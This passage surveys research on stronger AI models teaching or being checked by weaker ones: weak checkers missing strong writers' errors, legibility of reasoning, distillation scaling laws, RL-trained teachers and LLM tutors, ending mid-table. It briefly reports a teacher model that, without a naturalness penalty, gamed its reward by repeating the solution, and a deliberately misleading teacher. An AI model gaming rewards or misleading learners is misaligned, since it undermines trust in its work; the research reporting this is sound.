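In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the writer as well as the checker by having 15 models check solutions written by the same 15 models, none of which had been trained to write for a checker. The checkers recognised most correct solutions whoever had written them, but they caught a much smaller share of the stronger writers' mistakes. On mathematics, one checker with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of a fairly weak writer's wrong solutions but only 17% of a much stronger writer's. The comparison used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so the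 stronger writers were not simply failing on harder problems.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weaker models' solutions tend to contain contradictions or visible errors. A stronger model might overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A stronger checker helped on problems of medium difficulty but made little difference on the hardest ones.

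When a checker catches a smaller share of a stronger writer's mistakes, the number it misses may barely change, because the stronger writer makes fewer. Suppose one model gets 50 problems in 100 wrong and a stronger one gets 20 wrong, and the checker catches 68% of the first model's mistakes and 17% of the second's. It would miss about 16 wrong solutions from the first model and 17 from the second. The stronger model would help the user by solving more problems, but the checker would be almost useless for catching its mistakes.

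The study also measures how well mistakes are hidden, which is different from how clearly a correct solution is written. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took correct solutions by 12 models, cut off the reasoning at various points, and had two much smaller models continue from there. A model scores well if the smaller models often reach the right answer from its partial reasoning, averaged over all the cut-off points. This is a fixed-task comparison, because it uses only problems that all 12 models had solved.

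Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a writer's accuracy and its usefulness to weaker models. The most accurate writer, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in usefulness, but two of the four most accurate, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third. If we rank the 12 models by overall accuracy and by usefulness, the correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from chance with so few models.

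Comparing models of different sizes from the same series removes some of the differences in training. There are three such pairs:

| Series | Less accurate model | Its rank for usefulness | More accurate model | Its rank for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20B (76%) | 9th | 120B (81%) | 11th |
| Qwen3 | 8B (57%) | 5th | 4B (64%) | 6th |
| Gemma 3 | 12B (49%) | 7th | 27B (53%) | 8th |

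In all three pairs, the more accurate model ranked lower for usefulness, but only by one or two places. The more accurate Qwen model was also the smaller of its pair, so the pattern follows accuracy rather than size. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and a related comparison had the opposite result. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly more accurate than its smaller distilled version (70% against 68%) and far more useful, ranking third against the smaller model's tenth.

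Length made a larger difference than accuracy. Models that wrote more were generally more useful to the small models, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps because they left fewer steps for the reader to supply. But longer solutions were harder for people who had only 45 seconds to check them. Developers who want legible reasoning therefore have to decide who will read it and how much time those readers will have.

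When a small model flagged a competition mathematics solution as wrong, it was more often right if the solution's writer had scored well for usefulness. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, probably because the checkers lacked the relevant facts and clear reasoning could not supply them. The study left out the leading commercial models, whose developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

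## Distillation from a teacher's probabilities

When a weak model fails to follow a written solution, the writing may be at fault. Distillation lets us test teaching without writing. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each prediction it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A student model can learn by copying these probabilities, which don't explain anything but carry a lot of information. If students taught this way still fail to benefit from stronger teachers, the difficulty of putting a skill into words can't be the only reason teaching lags behind performance.

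### What the student copies

In ordinary training, a model's loss on a passage depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really came next. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities replace that single right answer:

*loss = − Σ p(a) × log q(a)*

Here p(a) is the probability the teacher gives to token a, q(a) is the student's, and Σ sums over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Google trained smaller models in its Gemma 2 series with this loss (*Gemma 2*, 2024).

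Suppose a passage reads "She poured the tea into a", and the teacher gives "cup" 60%, "mug" 30% and "bowl" 10%. One student gives the same probabilities, while another swaps those for "mug" and "bowl". If the next word is "cup", ordinary training gives both students a loss of 0.51. Distillation gives the first a loss of 0.90 and the second 1.12, so the second learns from this one passage that people pour tea into mugs more often than into bowls. With ordinary training, it would have to train on many passages about tea to learn that.

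The teacher's probabilities for even quite unlikely tokens carry useful information. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) gave the student probabilities for only the 128 most likely of 32,168 tokens, and its loss on real text rose by 0.11. Adding the real next token as a second target removed nearly all of that increase.

In experiments with image classifiers, a better teacher has not always produced a better student. Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan reported in 2019 that distillation can fail when the teacher is far more capable than the student, and that stopping the teacher's training early helps. In 2020, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized model that learns from the large one and then teaches the small one. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), which places itself in this line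 of work, argues that a student can get better at copying its teacher without getting better at the task.

### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured this capacity gap in language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they varied the student's size and amount of training text with a fixed teacher, and in others they varied the teacher with a fixed student. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without the real next token as a target, so any difference between students of the same size and training came from the teacher.

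They measured performance by the loss on new text, where lower is better. A model with a loss of 2.5 typically gives the real next token a probability of about 8%, and one with a loss of 2.0 gives it about 14%. From 697 distillation runs, they fitted a formula for the student's loss. It is easiest to read in three parts:

*Lₛ = Lₜ + P × Q*

*P = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)*

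*Q = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lₛ | Student's loss after distillation | |
| Lₜ | Teacher's loss | |
| L₀ | Loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text | |
| N | Number of parameters in the student | |
| D | Number of tokens the student trains on | |
| A, α | Effect of the student's size | 2,243 and 0.321 |
| B, β | Effect of the amount of text | 24,181 and 0.637 |
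| γ | Exponent on the two effects together | 0.764 |
| c₀ | How fast P rises as an already strong teacher improves | 2.549 |
| c₁ | Additional steepness when the teacher is weak | 522.6 |
| d₁ | Ratio of Lₜ to L₀ around which P changes from one behaviour to the other | 1.315 |
| f₁ | How gradual that change is | 0.090 |

P × Q is the student's shortfall, or how far it ends up behind its teacher. Q shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more text. P grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The student therefore benefits from a better teacher only while the teacher's loss falls faster than the shortfall grows. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so the formula has no separate terms for them.

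For a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, the fitted values give a Q of 3.35 and predict a loss of 2.484 from ordinary training. The results for three teachers follow. Their sizes are estimates from the companion formula for ordinary training, assuming 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Teacher's loss | Teacher's approximate size | P | Shortfall (P × Q) | Student's loss | Improvement over ordinary training |
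|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6 billion | 0.009 | 0.031 | 2.531 | −0.047 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 0.075 | 0.252 | 2.452 | 0.032 |
| 2.0 | 8 billion | 0.140 | 0.468 | 2.468 | 0.016 |

The student does worse with the weakest teacher than with the text alone. The middle teacher is close to the best possible one. The strongest teacher's loss is 0.2 lower than the middle teacher's, but the shortfall grows by slightly more than that, so the student ends up a little worse. Teaching value halves from the middle teacher to the strongest, and the share of the skill gap closed falls from about 11% to 3%.

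Much of the remaining gap comes from the student's size rather than the teaching. According to the formula for ordinary training, a model of this size could not get below a loss of about 2.38 even with unlimited text, and Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation does not lower that limit. It can only help the student get closer to it with less text. The student could lower its loss by at most about 0.106, and it achieved 30% of that with the middle teacher and 15% with the strongest.

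The example shows the shape of the curve more reliably than its exact turning point, because the formula's predictions are typically accurate to within about 1%, or 0.025 here, and the last two students differ by only 0.016. The evidence that a better teacher can produce a worse student comes from the training runs, where the same rise appeared.

### Why a better teacher can be harder to learn from

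Busbridge and colleagues trace the problem to a difference in what the teacher and student can learn. They prove that it can arise in a simplified mathematical model where the task is a sum of components, the student can represent only some of them, and the teacher's output has a limited total strength.

Suppose there are four components, each with a true value of 1, and the squares of the teacher's values can add up to at most 1. The student can represent only the first component. If the teacher can also represent only the first, it gives that component a value of 1, and the student copies the correct value. A better teacher can represent all four, but has to give each a value of 0.5 to stay within the limit. Its values are closer to the truth overall, but the student now copies 0.5 for the first component instead of 1.

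A real language model does not have such a simple limit, so this proves only that a capacity gap is possible. Experiments with small neural networks produced the same pattern on an artificial task that mixed easy cases with hard ones. Students did worse when the teacher was too large, and also when a teacher of fixed size had trained on too much data, so size alone was not the cause.

In the language models, the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew each time the teacher improved. Small students matched their teachers worst where the teachers were most confident. We would expect this if a strong teacher can often predict what comes next from clues that a small student can't use. The result supports the idea that explanation may lag because of limits in the learner, and it shows that such limits matter even when the student learns from probabilities instead of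 prose.

### When a student beats its teacher

Some students reached a lower loss than their teacher. This happened with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters, when the student was larger than the teacher and trained for long enough. With still more training on the teacher's probabilities, the student's advantage disappeared as its loss rose towards the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything its teacher does, so with enough examples it copies the teacher's mistakes too.

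This explains why the student's advantage ends, but Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the student got ahead. Their formula can't reproduce these cases either, because the amount it adds to the teacher's loss is always positive.

### A rule for the size of the teacher

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed a much simpler rule, that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They made each student by pruning a teacher, which means deleting its least useful parts, and then trained the student to match the full teacher's probabilities and the real text. In two older series of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, the best results came from removing about 60% of the teacher's parameters, which makes the teacher about 2.5 times the size of the student.

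The sizes of the best pairs lie almost exactly on a straight line, but they would have to if the same degree of pruning worked best every time.

Zhang and colleagues then made students with 3 billion parameters from much larger models. The table gives scores on grade-school mathematics and on programming.

| Teacher | Teacher, maths | Student, maths | Teacher, programming | Student, programming |
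|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 24.1% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 53.4% | 3.6% | 28.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.8% | 10.4% | 34.2% | 18.5% |

Among the Llama 2 models, the teacher's mathematics score nearly quadrupled while the student's fell by more than half. However, the method changes the student along with the teacher. Pruning to 3 billion parameters removes a little over half of a 7-billion-parameter model but about 96% of a 70-billion-parameter one. If the students started as pruned copies of these teachers, as in the earlier experiments, the largest teacher's student began with far more damage, and its low scores may be due to the pruning as much as the teaching.

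The last row also suggests that a teacher's skill is not what holds its student back. Llama 3.1 was nearly as good as the largest Llama 2 model at mathematics and better at programming, yet it produced the best student of the four. But it was also newer and trained on far more text, so its student probably had a better start.

Busbridge and colleagues treat the proportional rule as a special case of their own law that applies when teachers have trained on the most efficient amount of text for their size. Even then, the best teacher doesn't have to be 2.5 times the size of the student. In the worked example, it was about 12 times the size.

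Both studies imply that a student of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from better teachers. Its training need not get worse, because whoever trains it can keep using an older or smaller teacher. But the best available teaching value levels off while the best available performance keeps rising, so the share of the gap closed falls. Larger students can benefit from stronger teachers. Under Zhang's rule, a student with 3 billion parameters needs a teacher with about 7.5 billion, and one with 30 billion needs about 75 billion. The lag therefore depends on whether the student's capacity grows with the teacher's.

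### Later evidence for and against the gap

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct confirmation. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text, and used each to teach a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When they increased the largest teacher's training from 30 to 300 billion tokens, its average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 42.7% to 46.6%, but the student's improvement over the same student without a teacher fell from 4.3% to 2.8%. After 300 billion tokens of training, a teacher no larger than the student taught it better than the largest teacher, which had 8 billion parameters.

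These differences are small and the benchmarks are noisy. Lu and Liu also tried six ways of mixing the teacher's probabilities with the real text and reported the best one for each teacher and type of test, which may have exaggerated the gains.

Their results also correct Busbridge and colleagues in two ways. First, a teacher's loss alone did not determine how much it helped the student. Loss predicted the student's improvement on text like the training data, but on other kinds of text, smaller teachers often helped more than larger ones with a lower loss. Second, teachers weaker than the student often helped it, provided that the student also learned from the real text. The weak teacher did harm in the worked example, where the student had nothing else to learn from.

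The gap also appears when the student learns from its own attempts. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, had students write solutions to mathematics problems, and then rewarded each token according to the teacher's probabilities:

*reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)*

The smallest student, which had half a billion parameters, reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Across all the pairs, larger teachers helped only until they were roughly the student's size. Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up with a higher score than the teacher. A teacher that scored 39.8% helped the largest student reach 77.7%, although that student could already solve most of the problems.

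Bao and colleagues also compared two teachers with similar scores. A student with 7 billion parameters reached 77.5% with a fully trained teacher that scored 63.6%, but only 73.8% with a larger teacher that scored 66.0%. The larger teacher was taken from early in its training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a teacher with a better score can produce a weaker student. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

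Some studies have found no decline in students' gains as teachers get larger. *ForkLeft* (2026) reports that students with 4 billion parameters gained an average of 2.9 percentage points from a teacher of the same size, 3.5 from one twice as large and 4.9 from one with 30 billion parameters. The students were diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right as their teachers do. The largest teacher used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, and a stronger teacher might still have produced smaller gains.

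In at least one case, the gap disappeared with longer training. *Implicit Neural Representation Facilitates Unified Universal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes an image model that at first learned less from a teacher larger than itself than from one of similar size. After enough passes through the data, up to 40 for image classification, it learned more from the larger teacher. A short experiment can therefore make slow learning look like a permanent limit. But longer training may not always help so much. Busbridge and colleagues found that the best teacher for a student of fixed size became only slightly stronger as the student trained on more text.

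Another way to reduce the gap is to change teachers as the student improves. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that start with a weaker teacher and move on to stronger ones. The teachers before the final one may be earlier versions of it or smaller models of the same type. Mirzadeh's teacher assistant is a similar idea, but intermediate models do not always help. Zhang and colleagues put a 5-billion-parameter model between their 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter student, and the student did slightly worse on all six benchmarks. That pair was already close to their recommended ratio, so there may have been little gap to reduce. They did not try an assistant with their 70-billion-parameter teacher, where the gap was largest.

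## Distillation from a teacher's written reasoning

To copy a teacher's probabilities, a developer needs its predictions for every token, but often can get only its text. Training small models on the written reasoning of strong ones has become the main way to pass on the ability to reason, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher writes one or more solutions to each problem, each with reasoning and an answer. The developer then selects or edits the solutions, often discarding those with wrong answers. The student trains on the resulting solutions as it would on any other text, without the teacher's probabilities.

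Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the odd divisors of 60. The teacher writes that 60 = 2² × 3 × 5, that the odd divisors are therefore 1, 3, 5 and 15, and that they add up to 24. The student learns to predict each piece of this text from the pieces before it. After training on thousands of such solutions, it should respond to a new problem by writing out similar steps.

This is closer to teaching by explanation, because the student gets only what a person reading the same solutions would get. The student has to work out anything the teacher leaves out of its text, or do without it.

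An earlier experiment was closer still to an ordinary lesson. Researchers already knew that people's explanations could teach language models, but not whether one model could teach a weaker one. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha and colleagues (2023) had a strong model step in with explanations while a weaker one answered questions. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) reports that these explanations improved the weaker model's answers, including some on later questions that came without an explanation. Teachers that adapted their explanations to the student did better. A deliberately misleading teacher could reduce the student's accuracy to chance, so the student evidently couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones.

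### When longer solutions and larger teachers stop helping

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The first comparison used long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length and reconsiders its steps, and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. The second used solutions from Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, so the stronger teacher's solutions were no more correct than the weaker one's. The table gives each student's average score, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

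| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
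| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every student with 7 billion or more did better with long ones. Students with up to 1.5 billion parameters did better with the smaller teacher, and the rest did better with the larger one. This resembles the capacity gap, but here the teacher's reasoning was in plain text.

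The evidence about length is stronger than the evidence about the teacher's size. A single benchmark with only 40 problems accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the smallest student lost with the larger teacher. With teachers from the Gemma and Llama series, the differences for small students were mostly within two points and did not always favour the smaller teacher. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, whose small teacher was a copy of itself, learned about as much from its own correct solutions (39.4%) as from those of a model 24 times its size (39.7%).

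Part of the harm from long solutions may come from repetition rather than a failure to understand them. In one published example, a small student trained on long solutions repeated itself without stopping, while one trained on short solutions stopped promptly with a wrong answer. Background knowledge also seems to matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter student already specialised in mathematics was harmed much less by long solutions than a general model of the same size.

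Li and colleagues then mixed the lessons, with one hard solution for every four easy ones.

| Lessons | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long solutions only | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short solutions only | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| One long to four short | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| Large teacher only | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher only | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| One large-teacher to four small-teacher | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Training on either mixture worked better than training on either of its components alone, so the small students could learn something from the harder solutions as long as most of the examples were easier. The mixing proportion was the one that worked best for the Qwen student on these same benchmarks, which may exaggerate that student's gain, but it also helped the Llama student. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* cites work from 2025 in which small students got sharply worse after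 training on even a little long reasoning.

### Large gains from DeepSeek-R1's solutions

At about the same time, developers reported large improvements in small models trained on the solutions of DeepSeek-R1. This Chinese model, with 671 billion parameters, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours those that earn a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and that its reasoning ability can be passed to smaller models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), small models learned more from R1's solutions than from the same kind of reinforcement learning applied directly to them. Students with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on programming and mathematics.

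Two students of different sizes were trained on the same set of about 17,000 R1 solutions, which the company Bespoke Labs had tidied up. R1 itself averages 82.9% on three tests in mathematics and science. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 39.2% to 46.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter student's from 53.2% to 71.5%. The teaching value was 7 points for the smaller student, which closed 17% of its skill gap with R1, and 18 points for the larger, which closed 62%.

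These gains do not contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who found that long solutions help larger students but can harm smaller ones. Their 7-billion-parameter student gained a little from long solutions, and their 32-billion-parameter student gained a lot. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, however, scored 33.5% when trained on long solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model in the R1 series, ten points lower than with short solutions.

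### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

R1's training rewarded it for solving problems, and its usefulness as a teacher was a by-product. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) instead trained a model to teach. Their teacher has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's size. It receives each question with its solution, so it only has to write an explanation that leads from one to the other.

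To score an explanation, the researchers show it to a student model of the same size, along with the question, and measure the probability that the student then gives to each token of the solution. They also measure how natural the explanation looks to a student that has seen only the question:

*reward = U − 3 × J*

*U = average log-probability of the solution's tokens + 0.01 × the lowest one*

*J = average mismatch over the explanation's tokens + 0.01 × the largest one*

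U is high when the explanation makes the solution easy to predict. The mismatch in J is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when teacher and student give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as those probabilities move apart. The reward includes the lowest and largest values so that one incomprehensible step still counts against an explanation whose other steps are easy. For each problem, the teacher writes 64 explanations, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

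An invented example shows why both parts are necessary. Asked for 17 × 24 without help, the student gives the right answer, 408, a probability of 10%, or a log-probability of −2.3. An explanation that splits the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 raises the probability to 60%, or −0.5. An explanation that only states "408" raises it to 99%, or −0.01, and would score highest if only U counted. But at the point where that explanation states the answer, a student that has seen only the question might give 408 a probability of 0.1%, while the teacher, which has seen the answer, gives it 99%. The mismatch for that token is about 6.8, a heavy penalty.

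When Cetin and colleagues removed J, the teacher learned to simply repeat the solution. Students trained on its text averaged 34.1%, five percentage points below the same model without any lessons. An explanation can therefore make a reader very confident of the right answer without teaching anything useful.

The teacher trained with the full reward wrote explanations for the same set of about 17,000 problems that the R1 solutions covered, and new students trained on the unedited explanations.

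| Student | Source of the lessons | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | Graduate-level science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7B | R1 (671B) | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B | Trained teacher (7B) | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B | QwQ (32B) | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| 32B | R1 (671B) | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
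| 32B | Trained teacher (7B) | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did at least as well as R1, even with a student more than four times its own size. Its lead was slight, since each student solved only one more of AIME's 30 problems with its lessons than with R1's. On a programming benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly better with R1's lessons. The small teacher's advantage was clearer with only 1,000 lessons, where its students averaged 47.4% and 71.4%, against 42.4% and 65.6% for R1's.

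Another of their experiments separates teaching from solving more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train the same 7-billion-parameter model to get correct answers. They then trained a fresh copy on its solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. That copy scored 38.6%, no better than the untrained model. The score was 43.9% when another language model first rewrote the solutions, and 50.5% when the copy was trained instead on explanations from the teacher rewarded for explaining. The two teachers had the same size and origin, but their usefulness differed greatly depending on what their training rewarded. This supports the idea that the ability to explain lags partly because developers have rewarded answers.

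The teacher's skill at explaining also carried over to the countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher had no training on these puzzles, but students that learned from its explanations of 16,000 puzzles did better than a model trained on the puzzles by reinforcement learning, which solved 50.8%.

However, the teacher is only partly independent of stronger models. Before its reinforcement learning began, it trained briefly on R1's reasoning to learn the format. In one published pair of samples, its explanation matches R1's almost word for word, which may be an error in the figure or a sign of how much it had memorised. When the researchers used the teacher from before reinforcement learning and picked the best of 16 explanations for each problem, students already made 90% of the gain they got from R1's lessons. The teacher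 also had detailed material to work from. For example, the solution to a programming problem about printing pages included both the code and a paragraph on why the formula works.

So a model can learn to teach well without being able to solve the problems itself, if it is given good solutions. These are easy to supply for exercises with known answers. For a new theorem, a stronger model would have to produce the solution first, as in the solver-translator setup that Kim and Lee built to avoid the legibility tax. Cetin and colleagues did not test whether a small teacher could explain a solution far beyond its own ability.

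### Choosing a teacher for a particular student

If a teacher's own score poorly predicts how well its students do, developers need another way to choose teachers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on 11 teachers' solutions to 5,000 problems, and repeated each pairing three times with fresh solutions. The rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' scores averaged 0.23. It was 0.49 for the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, and about zero for the smallest, with 3 billion. These figures are uncertain because there were only 11 teachers, but they fit the pattern that larger students make better use of strong teachers.

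Some of the weak correlation comes from differences between model families, since the two GPT-OSS teachers were poor for every student. Comparing only the four Qwen3 teachers reduces that problem:

| Qwen3 teacher | Its own score | 3B student | 7B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| 4B | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| 235B | 91.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
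| 30B | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 77.2 |

The two smaller students learned most from the teachers with the lowest scores. All five students learned least from the largest of the four teachers, though it was nearly the best at solving problems. Size seems to have mattered more than skill here, perhaps because larger models' writing is harder for small models to predict.

*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. Higher-scoring teachers still did not reliably produce better students, which rules out the simple explanation that some teachers' lessons contain more mistakes.

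Yang and colleagues propose choosing solutions that are unexpected but still within the student's reach. For each token, they find its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives it, and its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. They then divide one total by the other:

*rank-surprisal ratio = sum of ranks (each capped at 100) ÷ sum of surprisals*

A low ratio of rank to surprisal is good. A token to which the student already assigns 90% probability has rank 1 and surprisal 0.11, for a ratio of 9.5, so the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.1% that ranks 50th has a ratio of 7.2 and is probably too unfamiliar. A token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of 0.9, and the student would not have written it but can easily understand it.

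This ratio predicted the students' results much better than the teachers' scores did, with an average correlation of 0.86. The researchers also used it to pick one of six teachers for each student, based on a sample of 200 solutions. Their picks were close to the best possible, but they were all the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. That model also had the highest score of the six, so choosing by skill would have given the same result. Better evidence comes from using the ratio to choose individual solutions from 33 for each problem, which produced lessons that beat those of the best single teacher for four of the five students.

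Hu and colleagues suggest a nearly opposite rule. They estimate how much each correct solution would change the student, and train on the solutions that require the least change. When they chose from 30 teachers, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 52.4%, compared with 49.1% for the best rival method and 40.4% for the rank-surprisal ratio. Each team found that its own measure worked best, but they used different students and solutions, so neither rule is established.

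Results on other tasks support their shared conclusion that the strongest teacher is often not the best one. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), the correlation between teachers' and students' scores was −0.07 over nine teachers. All nine teachers whose reasoning averaged 725 characters or less produced usable students, but the two that averaged more than 1,200 did not. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from a stronger teacher with 7 billion, but did learn from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the teacher offers several ways to continue after each stretch of reasoning, and the student picks the one that suits it best.

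### Imitation and understanding

A student model learns to write text like its teacher's, which can raise its score without improving its grasp of the subject. So a student model's higher score after learning from a weaker teacher doesn't show that people would also learn more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one.

Li and colleagues found that when a small student trained on long solutions or on a large teacher's solutions, the words whose likelihood changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Cetin and colleagues cite an argument by Dacheng Li and others that the structure of the reasoning may matter even more than its correctness. The small number of solutions needed also supports this. A 32-billion-parameter student gained between 12 and 18 points from just 1,000 solutions, which is too few to cover much mathematics. The student had probably learned most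 of the mathematics already and learned from these solutions to use it more patiently.

The countdown experiment supports this reading. A student trained on R1's solutions to other problems solved almost the same puzzles as a model trained on countdown itself, with an overlap of more than 98.5%. Both kinds of training may mainly have taught the models to reason for longer. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) similarly describes teachers that receive extra information, such as the answer, as switches that control how much a student thinks. Students trained to move away from such a teacher's predictions reasoned for much longer. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 73.3% with a weak push away from the teacher, about ten points more than with a strong one.

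A change of style can still improve a student's reasoning. "Wait" often introduces a check, and a student that checks its work will catch some mistakes. The trained teacher's explanations of countdown puzzles also helped more than general practice in reasoning, so their content must have mattered in that case.

A student can solve quite different problems from its teacher. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter student with its teacher, Kimi K3, on 5,000 chemical reactions. The student solved 2,140 and the teacher 2,872. Both solved 1,375 of the same reactions, about 12% more than the 1,229 expected by chance. The paper also covers self-training, so some of the student's successes may not come from the teacher's lessons. We can't tell from a student's score alone whether it learned its teacher's method or found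 another.

These results are hard to apply to human learners. A person might read ten worked solutions, while the student models went through thousands several times. How well a lesson suits a model depends largely on how closely its wording matches the model's own, which may matter far less to someone who can rephrase an idea. People also usually know to check their work, so they may already have the habit that helps a small model most.

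## Language models as tutors for people

A tutor needs to notice a learner's misunderstanding and respond to it well, and a model that solves more problems will not necessarily do this better. Researchers have tested this by grading models' replies to students and by measuring how much students learn. In the graded replies, skill at solving problems is only loosely related to skill at teaching. The one large trial that gave comparable students different models found no reliable difference between the models, though it could have missed a moderate one.

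### Solving and teaching scores for the same models

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on seven tasks from school mathematics tutoring. In the first five, each model had to solve word problems, break solutions into guiding questions, judge whether a pupil's solution was right, find the first mistake in a solution, and reach the right answer after a conversation in which the pupil had proposed a wrong one. In the last two, it had to write the teacher's next reply, once with brief instructions to be useful and caring, and once with detailed instructions about nudging the pupil and asking guiding questions.

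Many different replies might help a confused pupil, so the researchers trained a small language model to grade them. They trained it on pairs of replies, in which the better one typically guided the pupil with a question or hint and the worse one gave away part of the solution. When the grader compared an expert teacher's reply with a novice's, it rated the expert's higher 84% of the time. A model's teaching score is the percentage of its replies that the grader rated higher than a real teacher's reply in the same conversation.

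| Model | Problems solved | Teaching, brief instructions | Teaching, detailed instructions | Detailed instructions, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% | 40% |
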